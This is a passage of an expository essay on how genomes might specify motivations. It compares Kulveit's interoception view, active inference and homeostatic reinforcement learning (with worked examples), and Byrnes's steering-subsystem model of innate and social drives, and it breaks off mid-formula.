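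Filan asked why people want such different things if they all start with the same goals. Kulveit's main answer was that they learn from different experiences. For instance, children who grow up in unstable or violent surroundings learn different expectations about risk. He also speculated that language gives people a second model of the world, which expands what they can want. DNA could never specify which career someone should choose, but he thinks it probably has room to make a simple animal look for food and mates, protect its body and, in a social species, perhaps seek high status.

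Genes could also produce some of the differences between people. Kulveit didn't discuss this in his answer, but it could fit his view, because two people might inherit slightly different fixed expectations or different bodily responses to the same event.

The sweater example makes it hard to separate beliefs from motives. In his 2018 essay, Kulveit accepted this and described a troubling case in which a person whose model of the world strongly predicts failure and suffering may act in ways that cause them, because this too reduces prediction error. Anyone who holds the view therefore has to explain why people act to fulfil some predictions and to prevent others. Presumably the fixed expectations normally determine what people do, but this depends on how strongly each prediction influences action.

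In 2019, the AI researcher Abram Demski asked how the brain would decide how much influence each of Kulveit's subprograms should have. He argued that if the brain credited whichever subprograms were active when a reward arrived, those with short-term plans would gain more influence than those with long-term plans, much as short terms of office make it hard for politicians to plan ahead. Kulveit replied that he had a different model in mind.

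### Which parts are known

The view combines four claims, and researchers could test each of them separately:

1. The genome states most goals in variables that older control systems already regulated.
2. These variables reach the cortex as sensed input, through interoception.
3. Learned concepts become tied to the variables because they help the brain predict them.
4. Social motives, such as wanting status or loving one's family, work in the same way as hunger.

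A later comment on *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* makes the same case as Kulveit's, but presents it as settled. According to this comment, evolution did "the obvious thing" and connected the newer parts of the brain to the older circuits through interoceptive inputs. Turner agreed that his post should have discussed the older circuits, but asked whether anyone knows that the rest is true. He expected some of it to happen, but wanted evidence that it gives the genome meaningful access to abstract concepts.

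Part of this view is established physiology. Older brain regions regulate temperature, fuel and water, and the cortex receives signals about the state of the body. It is therefore reasonable to say that, for hunger and cold, the genome specifies a goal in terms of a bodily variable. The claim that it specifies *most* goals this way is a conjecture, because nobody has a complete list of innate human motives from which to work out what share concern the body.

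It is also uncertain whether the cortex gets its goals by sensing the body or by some other route. Asterisk describes older brain regions sending "supervision signals" to the learning regions. These signals resemble the reward functions in AI training but are much more varied. In Kulveit's account, a cold person's brain senses a falling temperature, which conflicts with a fixed expectation. Alternatively, an old circuit could measure the temperature and send a separate signal that reinforces whatever she did just before she warmed up. She might feel cold in either case, but the feeling motivates her only in Kulveit's account.

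When Turner tried to summarise the view in 2022, Kulveit suggested imagining a less sharp distinction between sensory signals and reward signals. This is plausible, since the same circuit could produce both, but it makes the view harder to test. If every reward counts as a kind of bodily sensation, no experiment could show that a goal had reached the cortex by another route. The view is testable only if it allows for rewards that change behaviour without changing anything the brain can sense in the body.

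A third possibility is that the goal often doesn't have to reach the cortex. The cortex acts through older motor centres, so circuits there could favour or block an action themselves. A thirsty animal might then drink partly because these circuits had made drinking more likely, whatever its cortex had learned about water.

The claim most important to Turner's argument is that concepts become tied to bodily variables through prediction. If this is true, an innate circuit would not need to find a learned concept. In the later comment's version, the brain forms its concepts partly to predict the body, so the useful ones are connected to the body from the beginning. Hunger keeps correcting what people want throughout their lives, unlike the innate detector in Jacob Cannell's proxy matching, which eventually becomes unnecessary.

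This could help with shard theory's unsolved puzzle of why people's values are so similar. Turner himself has remarked that people's values attach to predictable things, such as food, dogs and family, even though the genome seems to define reward through shallow sensory cues. A child raised on bread and one raised on cassava learn different concepts of food, but they have nearly the same hunger. (Dogs are harder to explain in this way.)

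Learned connections between concepts and the body certainly exist. For example, the body releases insulin at the sight of a meal. The later comment gives another example, in which merely thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off the body's old fear responses, and people make plans to avoid that state. This shows that a learned thought can affect the body, but Turner's own theory also allows for that, because the brain could have learned the connection through reward. The example doesn't show that prediction formed the connection, or that people avoid armed strangers to avoid the bodily state rather than to avoid being shot.

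Prediction alone also can't explain what people come to care about. A high thermometer reading reliably predicts feeling ill, but people don't try to cure a fever by hiding the thermometer. The learner has to distinguish things that affect the body from things that only accompany changes in it. Active inference can make this distinction if the world model includes causes, because a person with such a model wouldn't expect to feel better after hiding the thermometer. How value spreads through the model is therefore as important to Kulveit's view as the bodily signals.

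### Love for family, and status

In his first exchange with Kulveit, in 2022, Turner also objected that he couldn't see how bodily variables would make love for family any easier to specify. He added that family may not be an especially hard case, because at least some relatives are usually close enough for a child to see and hear. He agreed that evolution already had ways of making animals balance complicated goals, such as feeding themselves and finding mates, before complex brains appeared. He also thought it possible, though not probable, that our ancestors had an innate food detector in a much simpler world model and that people inherited it.

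Kulveit had written that the genome could point to sex or love for family "relatively easily". In reply to Turner, he said that evolution reused goals and simple world models that older organisms already had, so it didn't need to locate goals in the learned world model. The old models and the learned one only had to share a few important variables, mostly through interoception. This explains how a shared variable would help, but Kulveit didn't say which bodily variable picks out family.

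This view explains a baby's attachment to its parents fairly naturally. Parents feed the baby, warm it and calm it down, so they affect the state of its body more than anything else does. A learner that cares about whatever affects its hunger and temperature would soon care about the parents.

Parents' love for a baby is harder for this view to explain. A newborn doesn't relieve its parents' hunger and it disrupts their sleep, so if only hunger and tiredness motivated them, they would avoid it. The genome could make a baby's cry or smell produce a strong bodily response in the parent, whose brain could then learn which baby causes it. But an innate detector for cries would have to trigger that response. Hearing would then detect the baby, and the body would only carry the result to the cortex. Turner has always accepted innate detectors of this kind.

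Status raises a similar difficulty. In April 2023 Kulveit argued that evolution had to encode drives that help people reproduce, as well as drives for food and shelter, and that a drive to seek status is probably still active in adults. This is a reason to expect such a drive, but it doesn't show that the drive works through the body. His 2018 essay described status as a variable that takes a lot of computation to track, and an old brainstem circuit cannot detect a colleague's promotion. One conjecture is that earlier animals had simple bodily responses to winning a fight or backing away from a rival, and that people learn to predict these responses in offices and schools.

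The rodent result on social isolation that Chen and Macosko cite is the best hint that social motives have their own evolutionarily old circuits. An isolated animal might seek company because it senses a change in its body, as Kulveit would expect. But the same circuits could also train the cortex directly through reward, without any signal from the body.

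## Two formal models of how a bodily variable becomes a goal

In Kulveit's account, a cold person warms herself because she cannot stop expecting to be warm. A simpler possibility is that her brain rewards her for warming up. Researchers have formalized the first idea as active inference and the second as homeostatic reinforcement learning, which defines reward as the reduction in the body's distance from its set points. Both models require the genome to supply a sensor, a preferred value and some measure of how much a deviation matters.

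### A fixed expectation of 37 degrees

Active inference measures how unexpected an observation is by its "surprise", the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model assigns to it. Suppose evolution has built in the expectation that body temperature *x* follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a mean of 37 degrees Celsius and a standard deviation of 0.5. The surprise is then

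−ln p(*x*) = (*x* − 37)² / (2 × 0.5²) + constant = 2(*x* − 37)² + constant.

The constant is the same at every temperature, so only the first term matters. It is 0 at 37 degrees and 2 × 2² = 8 at 35, so the total is 8 nats higher at 35 than at 37. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. A difference of 8 nats makes a reading of 35 about 3,000, or e⁸, times less likely than one of 37.) At 36 degrees the total is only 2 nats higher than at 37, so warming from 35 to 36 removes 6 nats and warming from 36 to 37 removes 2.

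This alone wouldn't make anyone put on a sweater, because an ordinary learner could get rid of the 8 nats by changing its expectation. Suppose it moves the expected temperature a tenth of the way towards the observed one after every reading. If the body stays at 35 degrees, the expectation falls from 37 to 36.8, then to 36.62, and is about 35.2 after twenty readings, so the agent has come to expect hypothermia. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the same point about free energy, an upper limit on surprise that an agent can calculate. An agent that minimises free energy without having any preferences ends up only with beliefs that fit its surroundings.

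With a fixed prior, the mean stays at 37 and the agent has to warm up instead. As Kulveit explained to Filan, the agent finds the right action by assuming it will reach the expected state and inferring what it must be doing to get there. In his example of the cup of tea, the agent infers the most likely position of the arm, and then the details of each muscle. Similarly, a cold person who expects to be at 37 degrees in half an hour can infer that she is probably about to walk to the fire, because sitting still would leave her at 35.

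In versions of the theory that involve planning, the agent gives each plan a score called its expected free energy:

G(plan) = expected surprise of the outcomes − expected information gain.

It chooses the plan with the lowest score. If neither plan would teach her anything, sitting still scores 8 nats worse than going to the fire. The same calculation can favour preventing a problem. In an example from *A Bayesian Account of Generalist and Specialist Formation*, a woman sitting comfortably at home doesn't expect to find an intruder in her kitchen, so she locks the door.

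### Reward as a fall in drive

Most reinforcement learning models explain how an animal learns to get rewards, but leave the modeller to decide what is rewarding. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) defines reward in terms of the body. It builds on the psychologist Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory, which dominated research on motivation in the 1940s and 1950s.

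They describe the body's state *H* by a list of regulated variables, such as glucose and temperature. Drive is the distance of this state from the set points:

D(*H*) = (Σ |*hᵢ** − *hᵢ*|ⁿ)^(1/*m*).

Here *hᵢ* is the current value of a variable, *hᵢ** is its set point, and *n* and *m* are adjustable numbers that determine how quickly drive grows. If an outcome changes the body's state by *K*, its reward is the fall in drive:

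r = D(*H*) − D(*H* + *K*).

With a single variable, setting *n* to 4 and *m* to 2 makes drive equal to the square of the deficit. The reward for a meal of 5 units then depends on how hungry the animal is:

- At a deficit of 10, the meal earns 10² − 5² = 75.
- At a deficit of 5, it earns 5² − 0² = 25.
- When the animal is sated, it earns 0² − 5² = −25, because it pushes the body past the set point.

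The model also predicts that animals will be cautious about risk. At a deficit of 10, a guaranteed meal of 5 units gives a reward of 75, while an even chance of 10 units or nothing gives an average reward of 50.

Other unmet needs reduce the reward value of food. If the hungry animal is also 10 units short of water, its total drive is √(10⁴ + 10⁴), or about 141, and the meal lowers it to √(5⁴ + 10⁴), or about 103. The meal's reward is therefore about 38, compared with 75 when the animal is only hungry. Keramati and Gutkin relate this to evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

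An ordinary learning system then uses these rewards. Hull couldn't explain why people want money, since a coin doesn't reduce any drive. In the newer model, a coin gains value through learning because it leads to food, as the bakery does in shard theory.

### Why seeking this reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin's main result is that an agent that maximises these rewards also minimises the deviation of its body from the set points. It holds for agents that discount the future, so that a reward *t* steps away counts for only γᵗ of its full value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on, until the body reaches its set points and drive is zero. The discounted sum of rewards is

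(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

D₁ appears twice, as −D₁ and as +γD₁, which together make −(1 − γ)D₁. In the same way, the two D₂ terms make −(1 − γ)γD₂. Collecting all the terms gives

sum of rewards = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The last bracket is the discounted sum of later drives. The agent can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so it can get more reward only by making this sum smaller.

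When γ is exactly 1, the term containing the later drives disappears and every route to the set point earns D₀. Here are three routes for an animal that starts with a deficit of 10:

| Route | Drive at each step | Total reward, γ = 0.9 | Total reward, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats at once | 100, 25, 0 | 97.5 | 100 |
| Waits, then eats | 100, 100, 25, 0 | 87.75 | 100 |
| Gets hungrier, then feasts | 100, 400, 0 | 60 | 100 |

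Without discounting, the agent has no reason to avoid the third route, even if a deficit of 20 could kill it, because the later feast fully compensates for the punishment of getting hungrier. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable, but this follows only if reward is the *change* in drive. An agent that paid a penalty at each step equal to its current drive would avoid the third route even without discounting.

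A learner also has to avoid fatal deviations without trying them first. In one simulation, Keramati and Gutkin started an agent 30 units from its set point, with no knowledge of which actions were good, and let it move one unit at a time. In a million trials it never went further than 40 units away, because it had learned that steps away from the set point were punishing, so it avoided lethal states without any concept of death. This works when danger increases gradually, as in starvation, but it wouldn't help near a cliff, where a single step can be fatal.

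### Where the models agree and where they differ

Keramati and Gutkin propose that drive is the same quantity as surprise. With the temperature prior above, drive would be 2(*x* − 37)², so warming from 35 to 36 degrees would give a reward of 6 and warming from 36 to 37 a reward of 2. The active inference agent's surprise falls by the same amounts, in nats. Both agents therefore warm themselves when cold and gain less from each further degree as they approach 37.

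Both models can also act before a bodily variable deviates. Mansfield and Cunningham gave rats a distinctive cue followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, every day for eight days. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day they gave only the cue, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response, because warming up early reduced the total deviation. An active inference agent could also learn it if its world model connected the cue with the coming drop in temperature. A model with set points can thus produce the anticipation that Sterling describes as allostasis.

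Neither model requires the brain to store a set point as a number. Some theorists think certain bodily variables just settle where opposing influences balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that a mathematical function can describe such a balance, with its lowest point acting as the set point.

The models differ more clearly in how they treat information. An active inference agent gains ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, by learning the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers, and loses 0.5 nats by cooling from 37 to 36.5 degrees for one step. With these numbers, it would accept being slightly cold to get the answer, even if the answer had nothing to do with keeping warm. A purely homeostatic agent would do so only if it had learned that such answers help it regulate its body.

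Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, suggest combining homeostatic reward with "intrinsic motivation", a reward that AI researchers give learning systems for exploring unfamiliar states. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) also treats the two kinds of reward as complementary. An agent with both rewards would be curious, like an active inference agent, so an experiment in which subjects sought information they could not use could count against the purely homeostatic model but would not establish active inference.

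Evidence about the brain's reward signals may not decide between the two models either. Yoshida and colleagues cite experiments in which dopamine responses change with an animal's internal state, as homeostatic reinforcement learning predicts. Active inference doesn't need a separate reward signal, but its supporters can interpret rewards as expected outcomes. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory to the brain's action-selection circuits and describes both learning and choice in that model as ways of minimising surprise.

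Most of the tests that Keramati and Gutkin propose would distinguish their model from older ones. For example, some earlier models imply that a hungry animal always values a larger meal more. Theirs implies that value rises with meal size, then falls once the meal is big enough to overshoot the set point. A Gaussian prior implies the same. Keramati and Gutkin also predict a brief burst of lever-pressing when the food per press suddenly drops to an eighth, because the animal waits as long as usual between presses and then finds it has received too little. A simple homeostat that responds whenever the level falls below a threshold would instead switch straight to a faster, steady rate.

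A better way to compare the two theories might be to change how confidently someone expects an outcome without changing how much she needs it. If expectations themselves motivate people, making a cold person more certain that she will stay cold should make her try less hard to get warm. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, this certainty should affect how hard she tries only if she also comes to think her efforts won't work.

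### The dark-room problem

An agent that only wanted to avoid surprise could apparently do so by staying in a dark, silent room. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss this objection in the form of a conversation. Friston distinguishes how variable the sensory signals are, H(*s*), from how surprising they are on average to an agent with a particular model of the world, H(*s* | *m*). A dark room makes the first quantity low, but an animal that evolved to expect food and changing surroundings would find the room very surprising, unlike an animal that evolved in caves. Thornton worries that this makes the theory true by definition, since one can explain any behaviour by choosing suitable expectations.

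If the dark room is cold enough to bring a person's temperature down to 35 degrees, the temperature prior gives her at least one reason to leave, because staying carries a penalty of 8 nats however accurately she predicted the drop. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* similarly suggests that animals have innate prior beliefs that make them avoid dehydration and low blood sugar. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, cite the philosopher Colin Klein's objection that someone lying in the dark could predict her growing hunger perfectly well without being motivated to eat. This is a good objection to ordinary predictions, and it shows why the bodily ones have to stay fixed. Active inference explains why people leave the dark room by assuming the kind of innate bodily goal that Kulveit thinks the genome provides.

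In a second article, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone therefore imagine a more comfortable room. A drip supplies the right nutrients, a thermostat maintains the right temperature, and other equipment meets the body's other needs. They think people would still want to leave this "Homeostatic Room".

Curiosity is one possible reason. Seth, Millidge and colleagues point out in *Curious Inferences* that the information term in expected free energy rewards an agent for exploring, because what it learns can reduce surprise later. Sun and Firestone object that people also replay favourite songs that no longer teach them anything, and that terminally ill people go on trips with little time left to use what they learn. Seth and colleagues admit that their approach may not explain in detail why people ride roller coasters or read poetry.

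The comfortable room is at least as hard for Keramati and Gutkin's model to handle. At the set points no action can reduce drive, so an agent rewarded only for reducing drive would stay on the drip indefinitely. Keramati and Gutkin accept that their theory covers only rewards with a corresponding regulatory system, and that extending it to social rewards and novelty is a major challenge. If people would leave the room, they must have innate motives beyond basic bodily maintenance, or learned wants that persist when the body needs nothing.

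One could add a set point for social contact. Yoshida and colleagues cite evidence that circuits in the hypothalamus regulate it in a similar way to food and water. The genome would still have to provide a way to detect social contact, and the amount a person has had is harder to measure than the concentration of her blood.

### Are fixed priors just desires?

People usually explain an action by a belief and a desire. A thirsty person wants to quench her thirst and believes that water will do it. Beliefs are supposed to change when they don't match the world, while desires lead people to change the world. The most ambitious form of predictive processing replaces both with predictions. Its critics consider a fixed prior, which is a prediction that doesn't change when it fails to match the world, to be a desire.

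The Gaussian prior supports this criticism. In an ordinary belief about temperature, the standard deviation would describe how much temperatures vary or how uncertain the agent is, but in the fixed prior it determines how hard the agent will work to stay at 37 degrees. With a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.5, a temperature of 35 would be only half a nat more surprising than 37, and the agent might not get up.

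Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, accept that their theory makes no essential difference between desires and beliefs. In their theory, predictions vary in precision, the confidence attached to them, which for a Gaussian is one divided by the variance. They think some predictions about the body have high precision from birth, while others gain it through habit or social learning.

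They explain hunger strikes the same way. Sun and Firestone had argued that a prediction such as "I drink water when I'm thirsty" can't be fixed, because people change their behaviour when they fast or learn that the water is unsafe. Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that a hunger striker's social expectations temporarily have higher precision than her bodily ones. Their reply works better if the fixed prior is about the body's state rather than behaviour. The hunger striker can then still feel hungry, as real hunger strikers do, while another goal outweighs her hunger.

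Pessimistic predictions are harder to explain. Sun and Firestone describe someone who expects to drink too much on a night out and takes less cash to prevent it. If predictions motivated her to fulfil them, she should drink more. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that an agent also learns when to fulfil a prediction and when to revise it. But she does neither at first. She believes the prediction and acts to make it false, apparently because she doesn't want to drink too much.

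Another reason to separate the two roles is that a fixed prior can bias the agent's estimate of its own temperature. Suppose the agent combines a fixed prior of 37 degrees with an equally precise reading from its body. If its real temperature is 35 degrees, its best estimate will be 36, halfway between the reading and the prior. Overestimating its temperature is dangerous for an animal that needs to notice the cold.

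Planning versions of active inference avoid this by using separate probability distributions for what the agent believes and what it prefers. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on assessing agency in AI systems, says that this preserves the traditional distinction between belief and desire. The separation answers the complaint that the theory has no room for desires, but it also gives up the claim to explain belief and desire as a single kind of state. The remaining advantage is that the agent can compare warmth with information in the same units. The difference in terminology hardly matters for the genome, which has to specify the preferred temperature and how strongly to defend it either way.

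Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, raises a separate problem about speed. If the brain passes on only prediction errors, and each carries little information, it may need many rounds of guessing to work out what is happening, which could take too long when a lion is approaching. Klein doesn't think this rules out all uses of prediction errors, since they seem to work well in controlling movement and learning from reward.

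### Saccharin and other pleasures that repair no deficit

Animals like the taste of saccharin, although it has no calories and so can't reduce an energy deficit. This looks like a counterexample to a theory that defines reward as the reduction of a deficit.

Keramati and Gutkin propose that, because digestion is too slow, the brain uses taste and smell to estimate what a mouthful will do to the body, and calculates reward from that estimate. In their model, saccharin is rewarding because sweetness usually means sugar, so the brain overestimates how much energy saccharin will provide.

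An experiment on thirst by McFarland supports the general idea. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and directly to the stomach in the other. Only the group that received water in the mouth learned to use the yellow key. Water satisfied the animals' thirst by either route, and the total amount they received determined when they stopped. The reward for drinking therefore seems to depend on sensing the water in the mouth, while satiation depends on what reaches the body.

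This explanation makes the theory less purely bodily, because a signal from the tongue now provides the immediate reward. Yoshida and colleagues say the connection between a taste and its effect on the body could be innate, learned or both. To the extent it is innate, the genome acts through the senses, a route Turner already allowed.

Very palatable food requires a larger change. People often go on eating it when they are full, so Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus *T* that doesn't depend on need:

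r = D(*H*) − D(*H* + *K*) + *T*.

In the earlier example, a meal of 5 units gave a sated animal a reward of −25. A bonus of 30 raises that reward to 5, so the animal eats the meal. When drive is the squared deficit, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by *T*/(2*K*), which is 3 units here. In the paper's simulations, agents with access to food that carried a bonus consistently ate past the original set point.

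The bonus describes overeating, but it no longer rewards the animal for correcting a bodily imbalance. It also suggests a test of the explanation for why animals like saccharin. If they have learned to associate sweetness with energy, they should gradually lose interest in saccharin when nothing sweet in their diet contains calories, whereas they should continue to like it if the genome makes sweetness rewarding in itself.

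## The view that a hardwired steering system trains the learner

If the genome can make sweetness rewarding in itself, it might do the same for many other things that don't correct an imbalance in the body. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, thinks the genome specifies a large set of innate drives, including social ones, and that all human desires come from these drives directly or indirectly.

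Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which learns from scratch, makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain. It includes the cortex, the cerebellum, the striatum (a region under the cortex that helps select actions) and the amygdala (which helps produce fear). The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that the genome specifies. These circuits run reflexes, regulate the body, and send rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem. A squirrel's cortex may learn in much the same way as a person's, but the squirrel's Steering Subsystem rewards it for burying nuts, while the person's gives rewards for gaining status.

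Steering circuits can change with experience, but only in limited ways. For example, a circuit in the hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive if the mouse keeps winning fights. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes compares this sort of change to a counter, which may store a single number, whereas a learning region may store millions.

The Steering Subsystem also has its own senses. Signals from the eyes go to the visual cortex and, separately, to the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that detects simple patterns. The neuroscientist David Linden has described this duplication as clumsy design, but Byrnes thinks the brain needs both systems. A mouse's innate escape from a looming shape can't depend on a learned concept of a bird, for the reason Turner gave, so it has to start from a detector in the brainstem.

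Byrnes's claim about desires includes high-minded ones. He thinks the wish for freedom that leads someone to go on hunger strike depends on innate drives, as her hunger does, though she may regard only the hunger as an urge and the wish as a product of reason. If somebody tells you that you ought to put pebbles in your ears, you will ask why, and the answers have to end in something that already motivates you. He thinks social drives play this role in ethics. As evidence, he says sociopaths can correctly answer questions about honour and justice without caring about either. He bases this partly on a couple of people he has known, which is thin evidence, but it illustrates how someone can understand a value without sharing it.

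### Learning from scratch and its critics

Byrnes defines a brain region as learning from scratch if its signals help the animal no more often than chance until it has learned something. The genome still supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how quickly each area learns. The digit-recognising network that Shuvaev and colleagues grew from a compressed genome doesn't meet this definition, because it could recognise most digits before any training. A genome could therefore build a cortex that is useful at birth, at least for simple tasks, but this result doesn't show whether the human genome does.

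Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph's (2023) claim that a newborn's cortex does not yet control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs, and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. He also notes that the cortex has a fairly similar structure throughout, although its areas do jobs as different as vision, language and planning. A single learning procedure could produce all these abilities from different inputs. But the cortex has three layers in some places and six or more in others, and the wiring between its areas is far from random. Byrnes regards these variations as different settings of one procedure, and acknowledges that opinions vary.

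A decisive counterexample to Byrnes's view is hard to find. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns stick out their tongues to imitate adults, since flashing lights and bursts of music have the same effect. A three-month-old has already been awake for about 4 million seconds, so it might have learned an ability that looks innate. If the ability is innate, the brainstem might produce it rather than the cortex. These are reasonable cautions, but together they let Byrnes explain away almost any finding about how infants behave. A better test would be to look for a useful, unlearned behaviour that the cortex produces.

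Other critics have questioned whether the idea of learning from scratch makes sense for a brain. One asked when a brain, which grows gradually, could count as "randomly initialized", and another doubted that learning from scratch was compatible with strong innate expectations. Byrnes replied that some image-recognition networks have a built-in preference for patterns among neighbouring pixels but still have to learn the patterns. He suggested imagining computer code that did the same useful things as the cortex for the same reasons, and asking whether it would look like a learning-from-scratch algorithm.

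A reader also suggested that curiosity might arise from how the cortex is organised, without help from the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes answered that some circuit has to connect activity in the cortex with reward. He admitted that when this circuit runs from the cortex to the brainstem, assigning it to one or the other is a little arbitrary. The claim that all desires start in the Steering Subsystem therefore depends partly on where he places the boundary between the two.

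### From a thought to a walk to the bakery

The two subsystems have to work together whenever someone makes a decision. Suppose a woman at home on a Sunday morning thinks of walking to the bakery. In Byrnes's model, this happens:

1. Her cortex produces the thought. Her senses and her world model limit what she can think, so she can imagine holding a loaf but can't believe she already has one.
2. A large set of learned predictors, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, respond to the thought. Each forecasts a different signal from the Steering Subsystem. One might forecast the taste of food, another goosebumps, another tears. Byrnes thinks there are hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum and amygdala.
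3. The steering circuits combine these forecasts with what they detect for themselves, such as hunger or pain. One result is the thought's valence, an overall measure of how good or bad it is.
4. If the valence is high, the thought persists, starts to control her movements, and leads to further thoughts about her coat and her purse. If it is very negative, the thought disappears and the cortex produces another.
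5. The signals that the steering circuits actually produce then correct the forecasts. Valence also trains the cortex to produce better thoughts in future.

A Thought Assessor begins with connections from many cells in the cortex. The connections that help predict its signal keep their influence, and the others lose it. Suppose that food in the mouth produces a signal of 1, and that each time someone buys a loaf, the forecast moves a fifth of the way towards that value. The thought of the bakery first produces a forecast of 0, then 0.2, then 0.36, and after ten loaves about 0.89. The genome specifies where the forecast goes and which signal corrects it, but not which cells represent the bakery.

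A formula much cruder than anything Byrnes proposes shows what the steering circuits can do with such a forecast:

valence = hunger × forecast of food − forecast of effort.

Suppose the forecast of food is 0.9, the forecast of effort is 0.3, and the thought of staying in to watch television has a valence of 0.1.

- When she is very hungry, with hunger at 1, the bakery scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and she goes.
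- When she is slightly hungry, at 0.4, it scores 0.36 − 0.3 = 0.06. The walk is still mildly attractive, but television is better.
- When she is full, at 0, it scores −0.3 and she dismisses the idea.

She knows the same things about the bakery in all three cases, and she doesn't have to learn anything new when she gets hungry again. Byrnes uses a similar comparison to explain why slightly hungry people often don't bother to go out for a meal.

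He thinks that people compare such plans partly by thinking of one and then the other, because both thoughts use many of the same cells. Similarly, Johnson and Redish found that when rats reached a fork in a maze, cells in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, represented one route and then the other.

The model also explains how imagined events can matter to people. The assessors respond to cells that represent a thought, whether or not the thing being thought about is present. In Byrnes's example, a person can bring herself to tears by imagining kittens shivering in cold rain. One of her assessors has learned that this thought usually comes before crying, so it forecasts crying. The steering circuits receive only that forecast and no information about kittens or rain.

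One critic objected that assessors would learn too much. On this theory, a person who sees a spider land on an exercise bike in a dark basement should become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes accepts that she would, very slightly. The spider draws her attention, so she learns to fear mostly the spider, while the bike, the lighting and the basement each become weak evidence of danger. Her fear of bikes would become noticeable if she saw spiders on five bikes in five different places, and seeing a series of bikes without spiders would remove it.

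Cannell raised the opposite worry about imprinting, that the cortex might only learn to copy the crude detector. Byrnes suggests that in goslings, the brainstem's detector for mother-like objects trains an assessor on what the gosling sees, but only between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. The training then stops for good, so the assessor would keep responding to the particular goose it was trained on. A reader replied that the gosling's world model keeps changing, so a frozen assessor might gradually stop recognising that goose. Byrnes agreed that this could happen, and he describes his account of imprinting as speculation.

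### Reacting to other people's feelings

An assessor needs a signal to predict. Food in the mouth provides one, but many social events don't. If an acquaintance makes a remark about politics that implies you are stupid, you will probably feel hurt, although no detector in the brainstem can recognise such an insult. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem, and proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint that he revised in May. In an earlier version, he compares the learned world model to a huge table of unlabelled entries, in which "pattern 387294" implies "pattern 579823".

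Byrnes's solution uses the concepts that people learn for their own bodily feelings. Suppose a man called Ahmed notices his friend Zoe looking tense:

1. Crude innate detectors in Ahmed's brainstem respond to her face or voice. They trigger what Byrnes calls the social attention reflex, which turns his attention to her.
2. For a fraction of a second, the reflex also turns his attention away from his own body. His concepts of bodily feelings are then free to match what he sees and knows of Zoe, so his concept of tension becomes active.
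3. One of his assessors has learned, from his own experience, that this concept goes with real tension in the body. It now responds to the concept as usual.
4. A gate that opens only during the reflex passes the response to a circuit for reacting to other people. His steering circuits have received a signal about how Zoe seems to feel.

The assessor must learn only while Ahmed is paying attention to his own body. Otherwise, it would start to unlearn the connection between the concept of anger and the state of being angry whenever he calmly read about a furious character in a novel.

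Byrnes then sketches a circuit that could produce both compassion and spite. Roughly,

valence = importance × friendliness × how pleased the other person seems.

Friendliness is positive for friends and negative for enemies, so Zoe's distress makes Ahmed feel bad if she is a friend and good if she is an enemy. Importance depends on how aroused he becomes when he notices someone, so his boss's mood affects him more than his neighbour's.

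The same circuit could make people want admiration. It is most active when somebody speaks to Ahmed or looks him in the eye, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about him. He therefore gets much of his social reward from people who seem pleased while thinking about him, and learns to seek their approval. Rita's remark hurts because he has learned to associate it with her disapproval.

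Byrnes doesn't think the most compassionate people are the ones who most want admiration, even though he proposes that one circuit produces both motives. His explanation is that people differ in what triggers the circuit. Someone who responds strongly to eye contact but hardly notices people across the street will get most of her social rewards when others are thinking about her, so she will come to want admiration more than other people's happiness. Researchers could test this by measuring those responses, though Byrnes reports no such study.

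Another critic doubted that the thought "she's happy" has enough in common with feeling happy to set off the same assessor. Byrnes replied that the two need only overlap, as "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" do. It remains unclear how much overlap the mechanism needs, and every later step depends on the answer.

Byrnes's theory predicts that innate social reactions respond directly only to what other people seem to feel, not to what they see or think. Ahmed can imagine Zoe looking at a saxophone, but his steering circuits have no signal for saxophones. Animal experiments are less helpful. Rats will free a trapped companion if they are on friendly terms with it, but Byrnes grants that they may simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. He is confident about the innate detectors and the assessors, but calls the specific social circuits he proposes speculative and "oversimplified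 at best".

### Counting types of neuron

Neuroscientists once expected to find the greatest variety of neurons in the cortex, which on one estimate might contain 1,000 types. It turned out to lie in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and Chen and Macosko also compare how variety increases with the size of a region. Suppose that the number of types *T* in a region with *N* neurons follows a power law:

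*T* = *c* × *N*ᵏ.

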